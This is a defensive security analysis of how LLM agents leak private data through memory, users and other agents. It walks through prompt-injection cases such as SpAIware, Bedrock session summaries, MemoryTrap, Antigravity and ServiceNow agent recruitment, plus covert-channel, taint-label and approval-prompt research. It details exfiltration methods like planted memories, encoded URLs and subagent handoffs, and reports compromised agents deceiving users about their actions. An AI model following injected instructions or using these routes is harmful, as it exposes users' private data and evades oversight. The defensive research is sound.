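The low speed offers little protection for a short secret. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, so an agent can convey it exactly with two visits, each to a page chosen from the same set of 1,000. The agent can reveal whether the employee has a job offer by either making or not making a single request.

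The agent can also find what is valuable. It can read thousands of emails and send only the answer to a question about them. dyb reports that in Paul's attack, Claude inferred the user's hometown, which it had never been told, from the name of a high-school hackathon.

The number of bits does not measure harm. If one employee in a hundred has a job offer, an accurate yes-or-no signal carries about 0.08 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. But when the answer is yes, the outsider learns about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100) about that employee, who may suffer serious consequences.

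Measuring capacity is still useful because it can distinguish agents that would have identical labels. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) argues that any claim about a covert channel, a route that nobody designed for communication, must include the channel's capacity. Its monitor keeps a running total of the information an agent's output could carry, including in encodings that label tracking would miss.

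A limit on this total could prevent the theft of a document and, if low enough, of a password. To protect a yes-or-no fact completely, the limit would have to be zero, which means that nothing the outsider could see could depend on the private data. The limit would also have to apply across sessions, because an agent that could leak 36 bits per session could leak a random nine-character string in two sessions.

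## Memory that carries data and instructions between sessions

Most agents keep something from one session to the next, so a leak can begin in one session and finish in another. Persistent memory is any stored material that can reach the model in a later session. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts saved memories, search stores, working files, databases and the state of connected applications as persistent memory. So are the instruction file that a programming agent reads with each project and the office assistant's notes. Those notes load into every session, whereas other stored material reaches the model only when the agent opens a file or a search returns it.

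Memory can carry an attacker's instructions, which threatens integrity, or private data, which threatens confidentiality. *MemHarmBench* (2026) gives an example in which memory carries only an instruction. An imported note contains an instruction to name a company called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and the agent saves it as a default rule. When the user later asks for a routine summary that should name Northstar Travel, the agent names Harbor Clearing instead. The agent still completes the task, so the user may not notice the substitution.

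Private data can move in the same way. In a test by Cai and colleagues, a stored financial forecast reached a report in a later session, and a defence that discarded its labels at the end of each session did not detect this. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that without compulsory labels on memory, a system cannot tell one user's preferences from a group's sensitive material, so data leaks between sessions by default.

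Xie and colleagues compare stored injections to stored cross-site scripting, in which a website saves an attacker's code, for instance in a comment, and a later visitor's browser runs it. In both cases, the harm can occur long after the attacker has left.

### Two sessions without a toxic flow

Suppose the office assistant has fetch_page and save_note on Monday, and search_files and post_to_channel on Tuesday. The notes load on both days.

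1. On Monday, the employee asks the agent to look up a supplier. The supplier's page contains an injected instruction, and the agent saves it in a note as though it were the employee's own preference.
2. The session ends. The agent's context disappears, but the note remains.
3. On Tuesday, the note loads into a new session. The employee asks a question about a contract, and the agent finds the contract with search_files.
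4. The agent follows the note and posts part of the contract to the channel, where the outsider reads it.

Neither session has all three labels, even with fetch_page correctly labelled as a sink.

| Session | Untrusted sources | Private sources | Sinks | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The note connects the two sessions, but save_note has no label because it doesn't return a stranger's text or send anything to an outsider. Loading the notes on Tuesday is not a tool call. Only Monday's context recorded that a stranger supplied the instruction, and that context no longer exists.

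Notes can also carry private data into a session that reads hostile pages. Suppose the agent saves a figure from the contract in a note on Tuesday. On Wednesday it again has only fetch_page and save_note, neither of which returns private data. But the figure loads with the notes, and a hostile page can lead the agent to fetch a web address that contains it. An agent with only these two tools is therefore safe only if its notes contain nothing private.

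Checking who wrote a note does not help much. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes an attacker who plants only parts of an attack in outside sources, then waits for the agent to summarise them and save the summary under its own name. A digital signature would correctly confirm that the agent wrote the summary, but not show what the agent had read first.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Some safety rules apply to one session at a time. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), inspired partly by Willison's lethal trifecta, lists three properties:

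- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] The agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] The agent can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these three properties within a session. Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context window. If a task needs all three properties in the same session, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

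Monday's session has A and C, and Tuesday's appears to have B and C. The office assistant therefore follows the rule on both days but still leaks the contract.

Meta could fairly reply that the note is an untrustworthy input, which would give Tuesday's session all three properties. But someone applying the rule on Tuesday would need to know where the note came from. For an agent with B and C, Meta suggests filtering the data in its context by author. The note's apparent author is the agent, so the filter would need a record of where the note's content came from, which Monday's session did not keep. The rule would also stop this leak if a "fresh" context excluded anything saved by a session that had read a stranger's text.

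The Rule of Two catches one case that the tool graph misses. In a session with only read_inbox and save_note, the graph has no sink, so it produces no findings. But read_inbox exposes the agent to untrusted input (A) and private data (B), and save_note changes state (C). Because the agent has all three properties, it would need supervision under the rule. Meta says that following the rule is not enough by itself, and that a user might blindly confirm a warning.

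### Scanning every tool the agent has ever had

A scan of Monday's and Tuesday's tools together would report 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 findings, one for each sink. A company that scans the full set of tools therefore gets a useful warning, even if its graph does not represent time.

However, both findings involve a single session in which the agent reads a page, searches the files and sends something out. Splitting the tools between two sessions looks like a sensible remedy, and the assistant was already set up that way.

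A combined scan can also miss the problem. If the employee uses one agent in a browser and another in an editor, and the two share a memory, each configuration can pass its own scan. If the employee uninstalls fetch_page on Monday evening, a scan on Tuesday finds no untrusted source, even though the note is still in memory.

A scanner can also miss memory built into the platform, because that memory may have no tool to label. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude took private details from such a memory. A scan of an agent with fetch_page and this kind of memory would count 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 findings.

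### SpAIware

The best-known early case is SpAIware, which Johann Rehberger demonstrated in ChatGPT's Mac app in 2024. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a hostile website or document could make ChatGPT save an instruction in its memory. In every later conversation, ChatGPT sent the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker in an image URL.

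Rehberger had reported in May 2024 that outsiders could plant false memories. OpenAI closed that report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. He sent a demonstration of the full theft in June, and OpenAI released a fix in September. The fix blocked the image requests, but websites could still write to ChatGPT's memory. ZombieAgent later exploited this remaining weakness and sent data out by a different route. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes attacks that still planted false memories about users in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

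OpenAI's choice was reasonable as a quick repair, but any planted instructions remain, and can take effect if a new way out appears.

### Amazon Bedrock's session summaries

SpAIware used a memory tool, which a scanner could have detected. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack in which no tool wrote the memory. The researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. With memory turned on, Bedrock uses a language model to summarise each session when it ends. It adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions, and developers can keep summaries for up to 365 days.

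In the demonstration, an attacker persuaded a user to give the assistant a link to a travel guide. The page contained hidden text aimed at the model that would write the summary, not at the ongoing conversation. The assistant answered the user normally, but the summary included the attacker's instructions. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and silently sent the details to the attacker's server through its tool for reading web pages.

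A monitor that followed only the second session would have found no hostile page. A tool graph could have shown that the assistant was risky if it labelled the web tool as a sink, but it would have had no node for the step that saved the instructions.

Amazon told Unit 42 that the problem was easy to mitigate with Bedrock's Guardrails, a filter that the researchers had left off. Unit 42 agrees that Bedrock's built-in protections can mitigate this attack, and does not consider it a flaw in the platform. A single injection that gets past the filter can still affect many later sessions.

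### Claude Code's memory files

Cisco found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt. If the user let the agent install a malicious software package, the package could overwrite those files. The changes then affected every project and survived a restart. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) calls the method MemoryTrap.

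In Cisco's demonstration, the altered agent gave harmful advice but did not steal data. It recommended storing an access key directly in the source code, which could expose the key to anyone able to read the repository.

Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which gives a planted memory less authority but does not prevent someone from planting it. According to Cisco, Anthropic's position is that scripts running as the user are allowed to change the agent's settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. This position is common in computer security, since malicious software running with a user's rights can do a lot of damage without an agent. But it also means that a program may have written text to a memory file without that text passing through the model or its tools.

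### How often stored instructions work

A stored injection has to get through several steps, which Xie and colleagues measured separately in 486 test cases with five models. The first session saved the attacker's content 77% of the time. Saved content reached the model in a later session 86% of the time, and the model acted on 65% of the content that reached it. The whole attack succeeded in 42% of cases. False facts worked 74% of the time, while instructions to change the agent's actions worked 36% of the time. A data leak would normally need such instructions.

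The design of the memory also affects how often an attack carries over into later tasks. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems with the model GPT-5.6 Luna by adding an attacker's text to one tool result and then letting the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. A simple attack affected at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the system. After another model refined the attack for each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

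Graphiti, which stores memory as a network of facts, was among the least affected systems. It nearly always stored the attacker's text but retrieved it in only about a third of later sessions, because its searches return short facts about relationships rather than the original passages. Old, harmless memories also crowded out the attacker's text. When each run began with about 50 earlier conversations, the attack affected later tasks less often in every system, and not at all in one called Letta.

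Yang and colleagues found that agents sometimes copied the attacker's text into new memories. With the refined attacks, between 0.6% and 17.5% of the sessions that retrieved the text got it only from these copies. Deleting the original entry would therefore not always remove the instruction.

In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested data theft. They used an email to plant an instruction in the memory of a simulated mail assistant. The assistant was to wait until the user mentioned a topic such as tax or health, then send that message to the attacker. The private data was in the user's own message, so the assistant did not need a tool to find it. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still succeeded 80% to 100% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% of the time on GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory.

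The researchers got these rates by optimising their attacks against copies of the agent, so a less persistent attacker would probably do worse. The rates still show that waiting a hundred sessions offers little protection.

### Labels that outlast the session

The missing record can be kept by storing a label with each memory. Das and colleagues tested a policy with four rules:

- A session becomes tainted when the agent reads from an untrusted source or retrieves a tainted memory.
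- A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
- Every memory written in a tainted session is tainted.
- The agent cannot use any sink in a tainted session.

They prove that this stops the attack. To send the data on Tuesday, the agent would need an untainted session. But it wrote the note on Monday after reading an untrusted page, so the note is tainted. Loading the note taints Tuesday's session, so the agent cannot send anything.

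The policy reduced the attack's success rate to 0% in every test. The table shows how much the policy impaired Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary work, measured by the average success rate across seven kinds of task.

| Type of memory | Tasks completed without the policy | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| List that the agent edits | 74% | 51% |
| Facts that a model extracts | 94% | 65% |
| Searchable pieces of past conversations | 99% | 71% |
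| Most recent conversations in full | 86% | 57% |

The worst effect, which does not show in the averages, was that some kinds of task became impossible. The assistant could not read the inbox and then send a reply in the same session, even if the user dictated the reply. The effect would be worse for the office assistant, because all its notes load in every session. One tainted note would block every sink in every later session until someone deleted the note.

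The proof also assumes that no tainted content enters a memory labelled untainted. It covers only attacks by outsiders, so it does not rule out an agent in an untainted session posting a private file by mistake.

Labelling individual memories would block less than labelling whole sessions. *AgentKernel* (2026) calls session labels sound but unusable, because one excerpt from a web page taints everything the agent saves that day. It instead labels each memory according to the passages that support it. This keeps memory usable but is less sound because, as the paper acknowledges, an attacker may be able to disguise which passages those are.

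Ouyang and Hou's system estimates how strongly each old memory influenced a new one, and passes on the "untrusted" label if the estimate is above a threshold. In one of their simulations, the estimate starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewriting. At the fifth step it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, so the system would drop the label at a threshold of 0.30, which works for a single rewriting. A lower threshold would keep the label, but would presumably also mark more harmless memories as untrusted.

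Files need labels too. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, stores labels in the file system's record of each file, so the labels survive the session and apply under any name the file has. Programs outside the shell can change these labels, so the protection depends on those programs not doing so maliciously. Even a correct label may not be enough without later checks. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that current defences typically check a memory when the agent writes it but not later.

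### SPA

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) combines stored labels with a planner that never sees the stored content. Its example is an agent that retrieves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. The invoice could contain an instruction that changes the agent's plan. It could also contain only the attacker's account number, which would misdirect the payment even if the agent did exactly what the user asked.

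For each request, a language model writes a complete plan before the agent calls any tool. The plan uses a small language with six kinds of step, including calling a tool, retrieving a stored result and choosing between branches. An ordinary program checks the plan and carries it out without changing it. If a step has to interpret a stranger's text, a separate model with no access to tools does that.

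SPA stores each result's value with its security labels and a description. The planner writes the description before the tool runs, so it cannot contain text from the tool's output. On Tuesday, a new planner's input includes only the fact that an invoice is stored and the kind of data it contains. If the plan uses the invoice, the program retrieves the value with its original labels.

Each value *v* has a confidentiality label *C*(*v*) and an integrity label *I*(*v*). It may go to a destination *d* only if

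*C*(*v*) ≤ *C*(*d*) and *I*(*v*) ≥ *I*(*d*).

Data can be sent to a destination only if the destination is cleared for data that secret and the data is as trustworthy as the destination requires. A value made from several others takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them, so a summary of a stranger's email is untrusted.

In the office assistant, Monday's instruction could not change Tuesday's plan, because the planner would receive only a description of the saved page. If the page instead supplied the name of a channel to post in, the integrity check would stop the post. SPA also applies a condition's label to every step inside its branches, which lets it catch implicit flows.

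### The AgentDojo-MQ results

AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection, resets the agent after each task, so it cannot test memory. Girrens and Wang turned its 97 tasks into AgentDojo-MQ, in which each task has two to five requests and later ones depend on earlier results. The attacker knows which tools the target task requires. All the tests used the small model GPT-5.4 nano.

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
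|---|---|---|---|
| Planner sees stored values, no label checks | 65.9% | 66.8% | 0.6% |
| Planner sees descriptions, no label checks | 62.5% | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| Planner sees descriptions, with label checks | 35.3% | 33.7% | 0.2% |

Hiding the stored values reduced retrieval only slightly. When an earlier request had stored a result, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. If cases where the earlier request stored nothing count as failures, the rates are 80.1% and 73.4%.

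The security results cannot show how much the stored labels would help against an attack like SpAIware or the one on Bedrock. With 949 attacks per version, 0.2% is about two successes and 0.3% about three. Girrens and Wang report that two of the successes with label checks were runs in which SPA had rejected the plan, so they may only be scoring errors. More importantly, the attack rarely worked even when the planner could read the stored values, and the researchers acknowledge that it only weakly tests delayed attacks through memory.

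### Why SPA blocked legitimate tasks

The integrity rule caused most of the drop from 62.5% to 35.3%. About 45% of the runs with label checks ended when SPA rejected the plan, typically because the plan passed a tool's untrusted output to a tool that required more trustworthy input.

Many ordinary tasks have this form. Paying a bill, for example, requires an account number from an invoice that comes from outside. The check depends only on where the number came from, so a genuine invoice and a forged one get the same label. If any input to a tool call is untrusted, SPA rejects the call and abandons the whole plan. It does not let the planner try again, because an attacker could exploit repeated attempts to find a plan that passes.

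The office assistant would have the same problem with public data. If posting required trusted input and the agent saved a supplier's opening hours on Monday, the employee could not have it post them to the channel on Tuesday. The confidentiality rule would allow the post because the hours are public, but the integrity rule would block it.

Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate requirements for each input to a tool, so that a payment tool could accept only a trusted account number but allow an untrusted message to the recipient. They also suggest letting an explicit check raise a value's integrity, for instance when the employee confirms that an account number is correct. Either change would probably recover some of the lost tasks, but someone would have to decide which inputs are dangerous, and a wrong decision could let the attacker's data through.

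## Leaks that pass through the user

Asking an employee to confirm an account number makes the employee part of the security system. A labelled tool graph has no node for the employee, because it treats the employee as the person the agent works for. The employee is already allowed to read the mail, files and contacts, so an answer that displays them seems to disclose nothing.

This is correct as long as the data stays with the user. Suppose the office assistant has only read_inbox, so the graph counts 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 findings. An outsider's email leads the agent to end its summary with a link that appears to open an invoice. The link points to the outsider's server, and its address contains a detail from the doctor's message. Nothing leaves while the employee reads the summary, but clicking the link sends the address to the server, and the outsider finds the detail in his log. The agent and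 the employee together violate noninterference, although the agent alone satisfies it because the outsider cannot see its answers.

An analyst could add the employee to the graph as a node that is both an untrusted source and a sink. Any tool that returns private data would then complete a toxic flow, so 56 of the 64 subsets of the six tools would get a finding, all except the eight with no private source. These findings would show the company little beyond the fact that its assistant has a user, which may be why scanners leave the user out.

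### What the user carries out and in

Clicking is the quickest way for an employee to leak data, but they can also do it by pasting or forwarding the agent's output. The agent might write text for the employee to paste into a supplier's support form and include a figure from a confidential file. Or the employee might ask for a summary of an email thread and forward it to everyone involved. If an injected instruction made the agent add a line from a different thread, the employee's own mail program sends that line out.

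A user can also leak data by approving an action. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, points out that in programming agents, the agent writes the description that the user approves. A compromised agent can therefore describe something harmless and run something else, an attack known as Lies-in-the-Loop. The graph may contain the right sink, but an analyst who discounts that sink because it needs approval is assuming that the description is true.

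The user can also bring in an attack. Suppose the assistant has only search_files and post_to_channel, which gives 0 × 1 × 1 = 0 findings. If an employee pastes a stranger's letter into the chat and asks what it means, any instructions in the letter reach the model through the user's message, which developers train it to obey, and not through a tool. A link can also put instructions in the user's message, as in SearchLeak, where a link to Microsoft's real site filled in the query. Files can carry instructions too. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes an attack that a malicious PDF or web page could trigger, which sent a user's recent conversation history to an outside server.

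### Declassification and who controls it

The employee sometimes wants private data to leave, for instance when asking the agent to send a supplier the office's delivery address. Such an authorised release, called declassification, is the usual exception to noninterference. Even a login page needs this exception. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic note in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* that a failed login reveals a little about the password by ruling out one guess.

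An attacker may try to exploit the exception. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a condition to prevent this. Declassification is robust if an attacker can influence neither what the system releases nor whether it releases anything. An active attacker, who interferes with the system, then learns no more than a passive one, who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line program that fails this test:

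```
p := u * s
```

Here *s* is secret, and the attacker can see *p* and change *u*. If *u* starts at zero, a passive attacker sees only zero and learns nothing about *s*, but an active attacker can set *u* to 1 and read *s*.

The condition can use the same notation as noninterference. Let V*ₐ*(*x*) be what the outsider sees when the private data is *x* and the attacker's input is *a*. Leaving aside programs that never finish, declassification is robust if, for all private data *x* and *y* and all attacks *a* and *b*,

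V*ₐ*(*x*) = V*ₐ*(*y*) implies V*_b_*(*x*) = V*_b_*(*y*).

If one attack cannot tell two secrets apart, no other attack may do so either.

The invoice link is not a robust release. If the outsider sends a harmless email, the summary contains no link and his log stays empty, whatever the doctor wrote. If he sends the hostile one and the employee clicks, the log depends on the doctor's message. In another case, the employee asks for the forecast at next week's destination, and the agent takes the town from a hotel booking and links to a weather site. Clicking this link also violates noninterference, because it reveals the town from the mail, but the release is robust if no attacker influenced the link.

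Robustness is too strict for an office, where a supplier who emails to ask for the delivery address has influenced what the agent releases. Myers and colleagues give the similar example of a shop that sells information and lets untrusted buyers choose which item they get. They solve this with endorsement, an explicit step that treats an untrusted input as trusted. Robustness is also too weak to be the only rule, because it permits an agent to post a private file by mistake when no attacker is involved.

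*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) gives a reason not to treat the employee's click as an endorsement of the link. Under its rule of transparent endorsement, a system should not endorse information that its provider could not have seen. In the paper's example of a sealed-bid auction, Bob submits Alice's bid plus one without being able to read hers, and the auctioneer should not accept this as Bob's own bid.

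The supplier's question passes this test because the supplier wrote it and knows everything in it. The invoice link fails because it came from the outsider, through the agent, but contains a medical detail that he could not read. Kanniwadi and Myers use the term "mauling" for changing untrusted data according to secrets one cannot see. The outsider can use a prompt injection to make the model do this for him.

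### "The user clicked, so the user consented"

A vendor could object that the click itself authorised the release. Spelled out, the argument needs these premises:

1. The employee chose to click the link.
2. The employee knew that a click sends the link's address to the server's owner.
3. The employee knew what the address contained and who owned the server.
4. The employee had the right to release that information.
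5. Anyone who knowingly chooses to send information they have the right to release has consented to its release.

If all five are true, the leak was an authorised declassification.

The first premise is true of the invoice link, and the fifth is plausible. The second is doubtful, because most people probably think of a click as opening a page, not as sending a message. Whether the fourth is true depends on the data. Employees can disclose their own medical details, but a customer list belongs to the company, so an employee's consent would not be enough.

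The third premise is false. The visible text of the link mentions an invoice, and the address behind it may be long and contain the detail in encoded form. Even an employee who inspected the address and recognised the detail could be wrong about who would receive it. An employee who agrees to send a tax number to the tax office has not agreed to send it to a stranger whose site has a similar name.

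This premise would be easier to meet if it required only that the employee could have checked the link, but people would then consent to whatever they failed to inspect. The employee also had little reason to inspect a link from their own assistant.

The argument does hold for an employee who reads the address, understands it, knows the recipient and clicks anyway. The release still isn't robust, because the outsider influenced what the agent offered. Requiring robustness seems too strict for a user this well informed, but it is a sensible default when the system cannot determine what the user knew.

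Some agent designs make each release of data explicit. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), the model can propose a release, but trusted code has to check it and record what it contains, where it may go and who authorised it. *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release to one exact message and one destination, and allows it only once. A link also fixes the message and the destination, but the employee may not see either of them.

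### Checkmarx's report and the vendors' replies

*Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, by the security company Checkmarx, distinguishes leaks that need no click, such as those through automatically loaded images, from leaks that need one. Checkmarx examined Microsoft's Copilot Chat and Google's Gemini. In Copilot Chat, it used an image to leak an access key from a developer's working environment, and it explained that an ordinary link could carry the same data after one click.

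Gemini does not display external images, which prevents the first kind of leak. It also removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as malicious, but an attacker can get around this filter by registering a new domain that the service has not yet flagged.

Checkmarx reported the problem to Google on 5 October 2025. Google closed the report four days later as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", explaining that the problem was not severe enough to track as a security bug. Checkmarx considers this answer acceptable as long as someone warns users that they are responsible for managing the risk.

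Microsoft received Checkmarx's report on 15 October and closed it on 4 November without a fix. It replied that the behaviour required several non-default actions by the user, did not reproduce reliably and came with warnings. It also assumes that people at work review and trust the code they choose to run. This reply is about code, and Checkmarx's account of the refusal is about the image leak. Microsoft therefore does not seem to have ruled on links, though Checkmarx expects that it would not fix those either.

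There are good reasons to let users decide whether to click a link. People use assistants to find things, and answers without links would be much less useful and harder to check. Ordinary web addresses often contain search terms, order numbers and long codes, so a filter cannot reliably tell which of these are private. Browsers and mail programs have always let people open unfamiliar links. A leak that needs a click also fails if the user ignores the link, whereas an image with data in its address leaks that data every time the client loads it.

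The comparison with email is imperfect because the invoice link gives the employee less chance to avoid the leak. A link in a phishing email contains only what the attacker already knew, and the victim usually has to type in a password before losing anything, a point at which people have learned to be careful. The agent has already put the private data in the invoice link, so the employee loses it by opening the page and has no later chance to reconsider. The link also comes from an assistant the employee asked for help, rather than from a stranger.

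Google may be right that it cannot feasibly prevent every leak of this kind, but partial measures are still possible, and OpenAI has adopted one.

### OpenAI's warning

ChatGPT checks links against OpenAI's index of public addresses. If a link is not in the index, ChatGPT may show a dialog titled "Check this link is safe", with a warning that the link is unverified and may share information from the conversation with another site. The dialog displays the address and has options to copy the link or open it. Opening the copied link in a browser sends the same data as opening it from the dialog.

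In March 2026, OpenAI described a more informative confirmation prompt. When Safe Url detects a possible leak, it either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information that would be sent and asks for confirmation. Small applications that the agent builds in ChatGPT run in a sandbox, which asks for consent if it detects unexpected communication. OpenAI also counts following a link as a possible sink, which many tool graphs do not.

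These dialogs fill some of the gaps in the consent argument. A user who sees the first dialog learns that a click can send data, which is the second premise. Displaying the data largely satisfies the third, although the user still has to judge who the recipient is. Neither dialog can establish that the user has the right to release an employer's data. Neither can display an implicit flow, such as a choice between two public pages, because there is no private text to show.

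OpenAI gave no figures in either announcement for how often users confirm.

### How often people notice

No experiment described here measured how often people click a link that contains their own private data. The closest evidence comes from studies of compromised agents and of approval prompts.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents they had compromised. Each person completed three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering mail, and was then asked whether they had seen anything unusual. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% spotted something, including those who were unsure. This rose to 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious.

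In the mail task, the agent leaked information in a reply and deleted the evidence. Only 9.3% of participants noticed the attack with the opening notice, and 15% with the interrupting alert. The researchers say the improvement was small because checking an email properly takes effort. People who missed an attack despite reminders or alerts often trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful product.

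The differences between warnings are uncertain. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results tables give groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the tables are right, the 15% in the mail task is about three people out of 20. The low rate of noticing with an ordinary notice is more convincing because it is based on more people.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval prompts. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send that report to the auditor. The request looks harmless by itself because the tool and the recipient are both permitted.

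The researchers divided 80 volunteers equally among four prompts. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Inputs, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
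| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further. After statistical adjustment, it did 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. It made no difference to violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either prompt.

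Users may do worse than this in everyday use. The volunteers' only job was to review requests, and half the requests were bad. An employee trying to finish other work might see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one. A better prompt also needs a program that can work out the consequence. The researchers' program detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test.

People also approve unnecessary actions when there is no attack. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve or reject each action allowed these seven 40.3% of the time.

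Users in another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but 148 of the 245 excessive actions (60.4%) went ahead, 133 of them with the user's personal approval. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomized, but fewer prompts evidently did not make people more careful with those that remained.

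Surveys and incident reports suggest that many prompts get little attention outside the laboratory. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

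An approval prompt can reduce leaks, but an attacker may get more than one attempt. If a user had a 24.2% chance of approving each unsafe request, the rate for Hossain and colleagues' best prompt, and each decision were independent, the chance of approving at least one of four would be 1 − 0.758⁴, or about 67%.

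## Leaks that pass through other agents

An agent can leak private data through another agent, as it can through a user, but no one has to click a link or approve a message. In the simplest case, one agent can read private data but has no sink, and it passes the data to another agent that has a sink but no private data of its own. The data can travel in a message, a shared file or a delegated task. A scan of either agent alone finds no toxic flow, because each lacks one of the three labels.

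### Two graphs without findings

Suppose the company splits the office assistant's six tools between two agents. The assistant keeps read_inbox, search_files, read_contacts and save_note. A publishing agent, run by the marketing department, gets fetch_page and post_to_channel. The assistant can send the publishing agent requests in ordinary language, such as a request to announce an office party.

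| Tools in the scan | Untrusted sources | Private sources | Sinks | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Publishing agent | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

The two agents together have the same 12 findings as a single agent with all six tools. In one finding, an outsider's email leads the assistant to use search_files to find a contract and then ask the publishing agent to post it as an announcement. The publishing agent has read nothing hostile through its own tools, and the request comes from inside the company, so it posts the contract.

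If the assistant sends its requests with a tool, the analyst has to decide whether to label that tool as a sink. Leaving it unlabelled seems reasonable, because the publishing agent is not an outsider. Labelling it as a sink would give the assistant 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 findings, which is right as long as the publishing agent can post in public. If marketing later restricted that agent to an internal notice board, the label would become wrong even though the assistant had not changed.

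Agents can also be connected without a messaging tool. They may share a memory, and ZombieAgent could spread between users by ordinary email.

### A browser helper in Google Antigravity

Many products divide a task among helper agents, often called subagents. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, which Willison summarised on 25 November 2025, describes a leak through a helper in Google's programming tool. A user asked the main agent to follow an integration guide from the web. An injected instruction in tiny type in the guide led the agent to collect code and access credentials from the user's project.

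A default setting stopped the agent's file-reading tool from opening the credentials file, so the agent printed the file with a terminal command. It put the data into a web address and told a browser subagent to open that address. The subagent could visit only sites on a list, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it.

A joint graph would have shown this leak, with the guide as the untrusted source, the project as the private source and the browser as the sink. The main agent's own graph might have been enough, because a tool that runs terminal commands can often send data too. PromptArmor found three other leaks in Antigravity that did not need the browser. Google knows every tool it gives to its own helpers, so it could analyse them together. Instead, it warns new users about data exfiltration. PromptArmor did not report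 the leak privately because Google had indicated that it already knew of such risks.

*AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark paper on leaks between agents, argues that current software for building agents checks what enters and leaves the whole system but cannot monitor or restrict the messages inside it. A monitor at the system's edge could still catch a request like the one in Antigravity, but only if it recognised the data or the destination.

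### ServiceNow agents that recruit each other

ServiceNow's Now Assist agents, which work with a company's support tickets and other records, can find one another and hand over tasks. The security company AppOmni showed how a user who could create tickets but not read other people's could exploit this by writing an instruction into the description of his own ticket.

An administrator then asked a ticket-categorising agent to process the attacker's ticket. This agent could only read and summarise tickets, so it recruited a record-management agent, which read a confidential ticket and copied its text into the attacker's ticket. Both agents ran with the administrator's permissions. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

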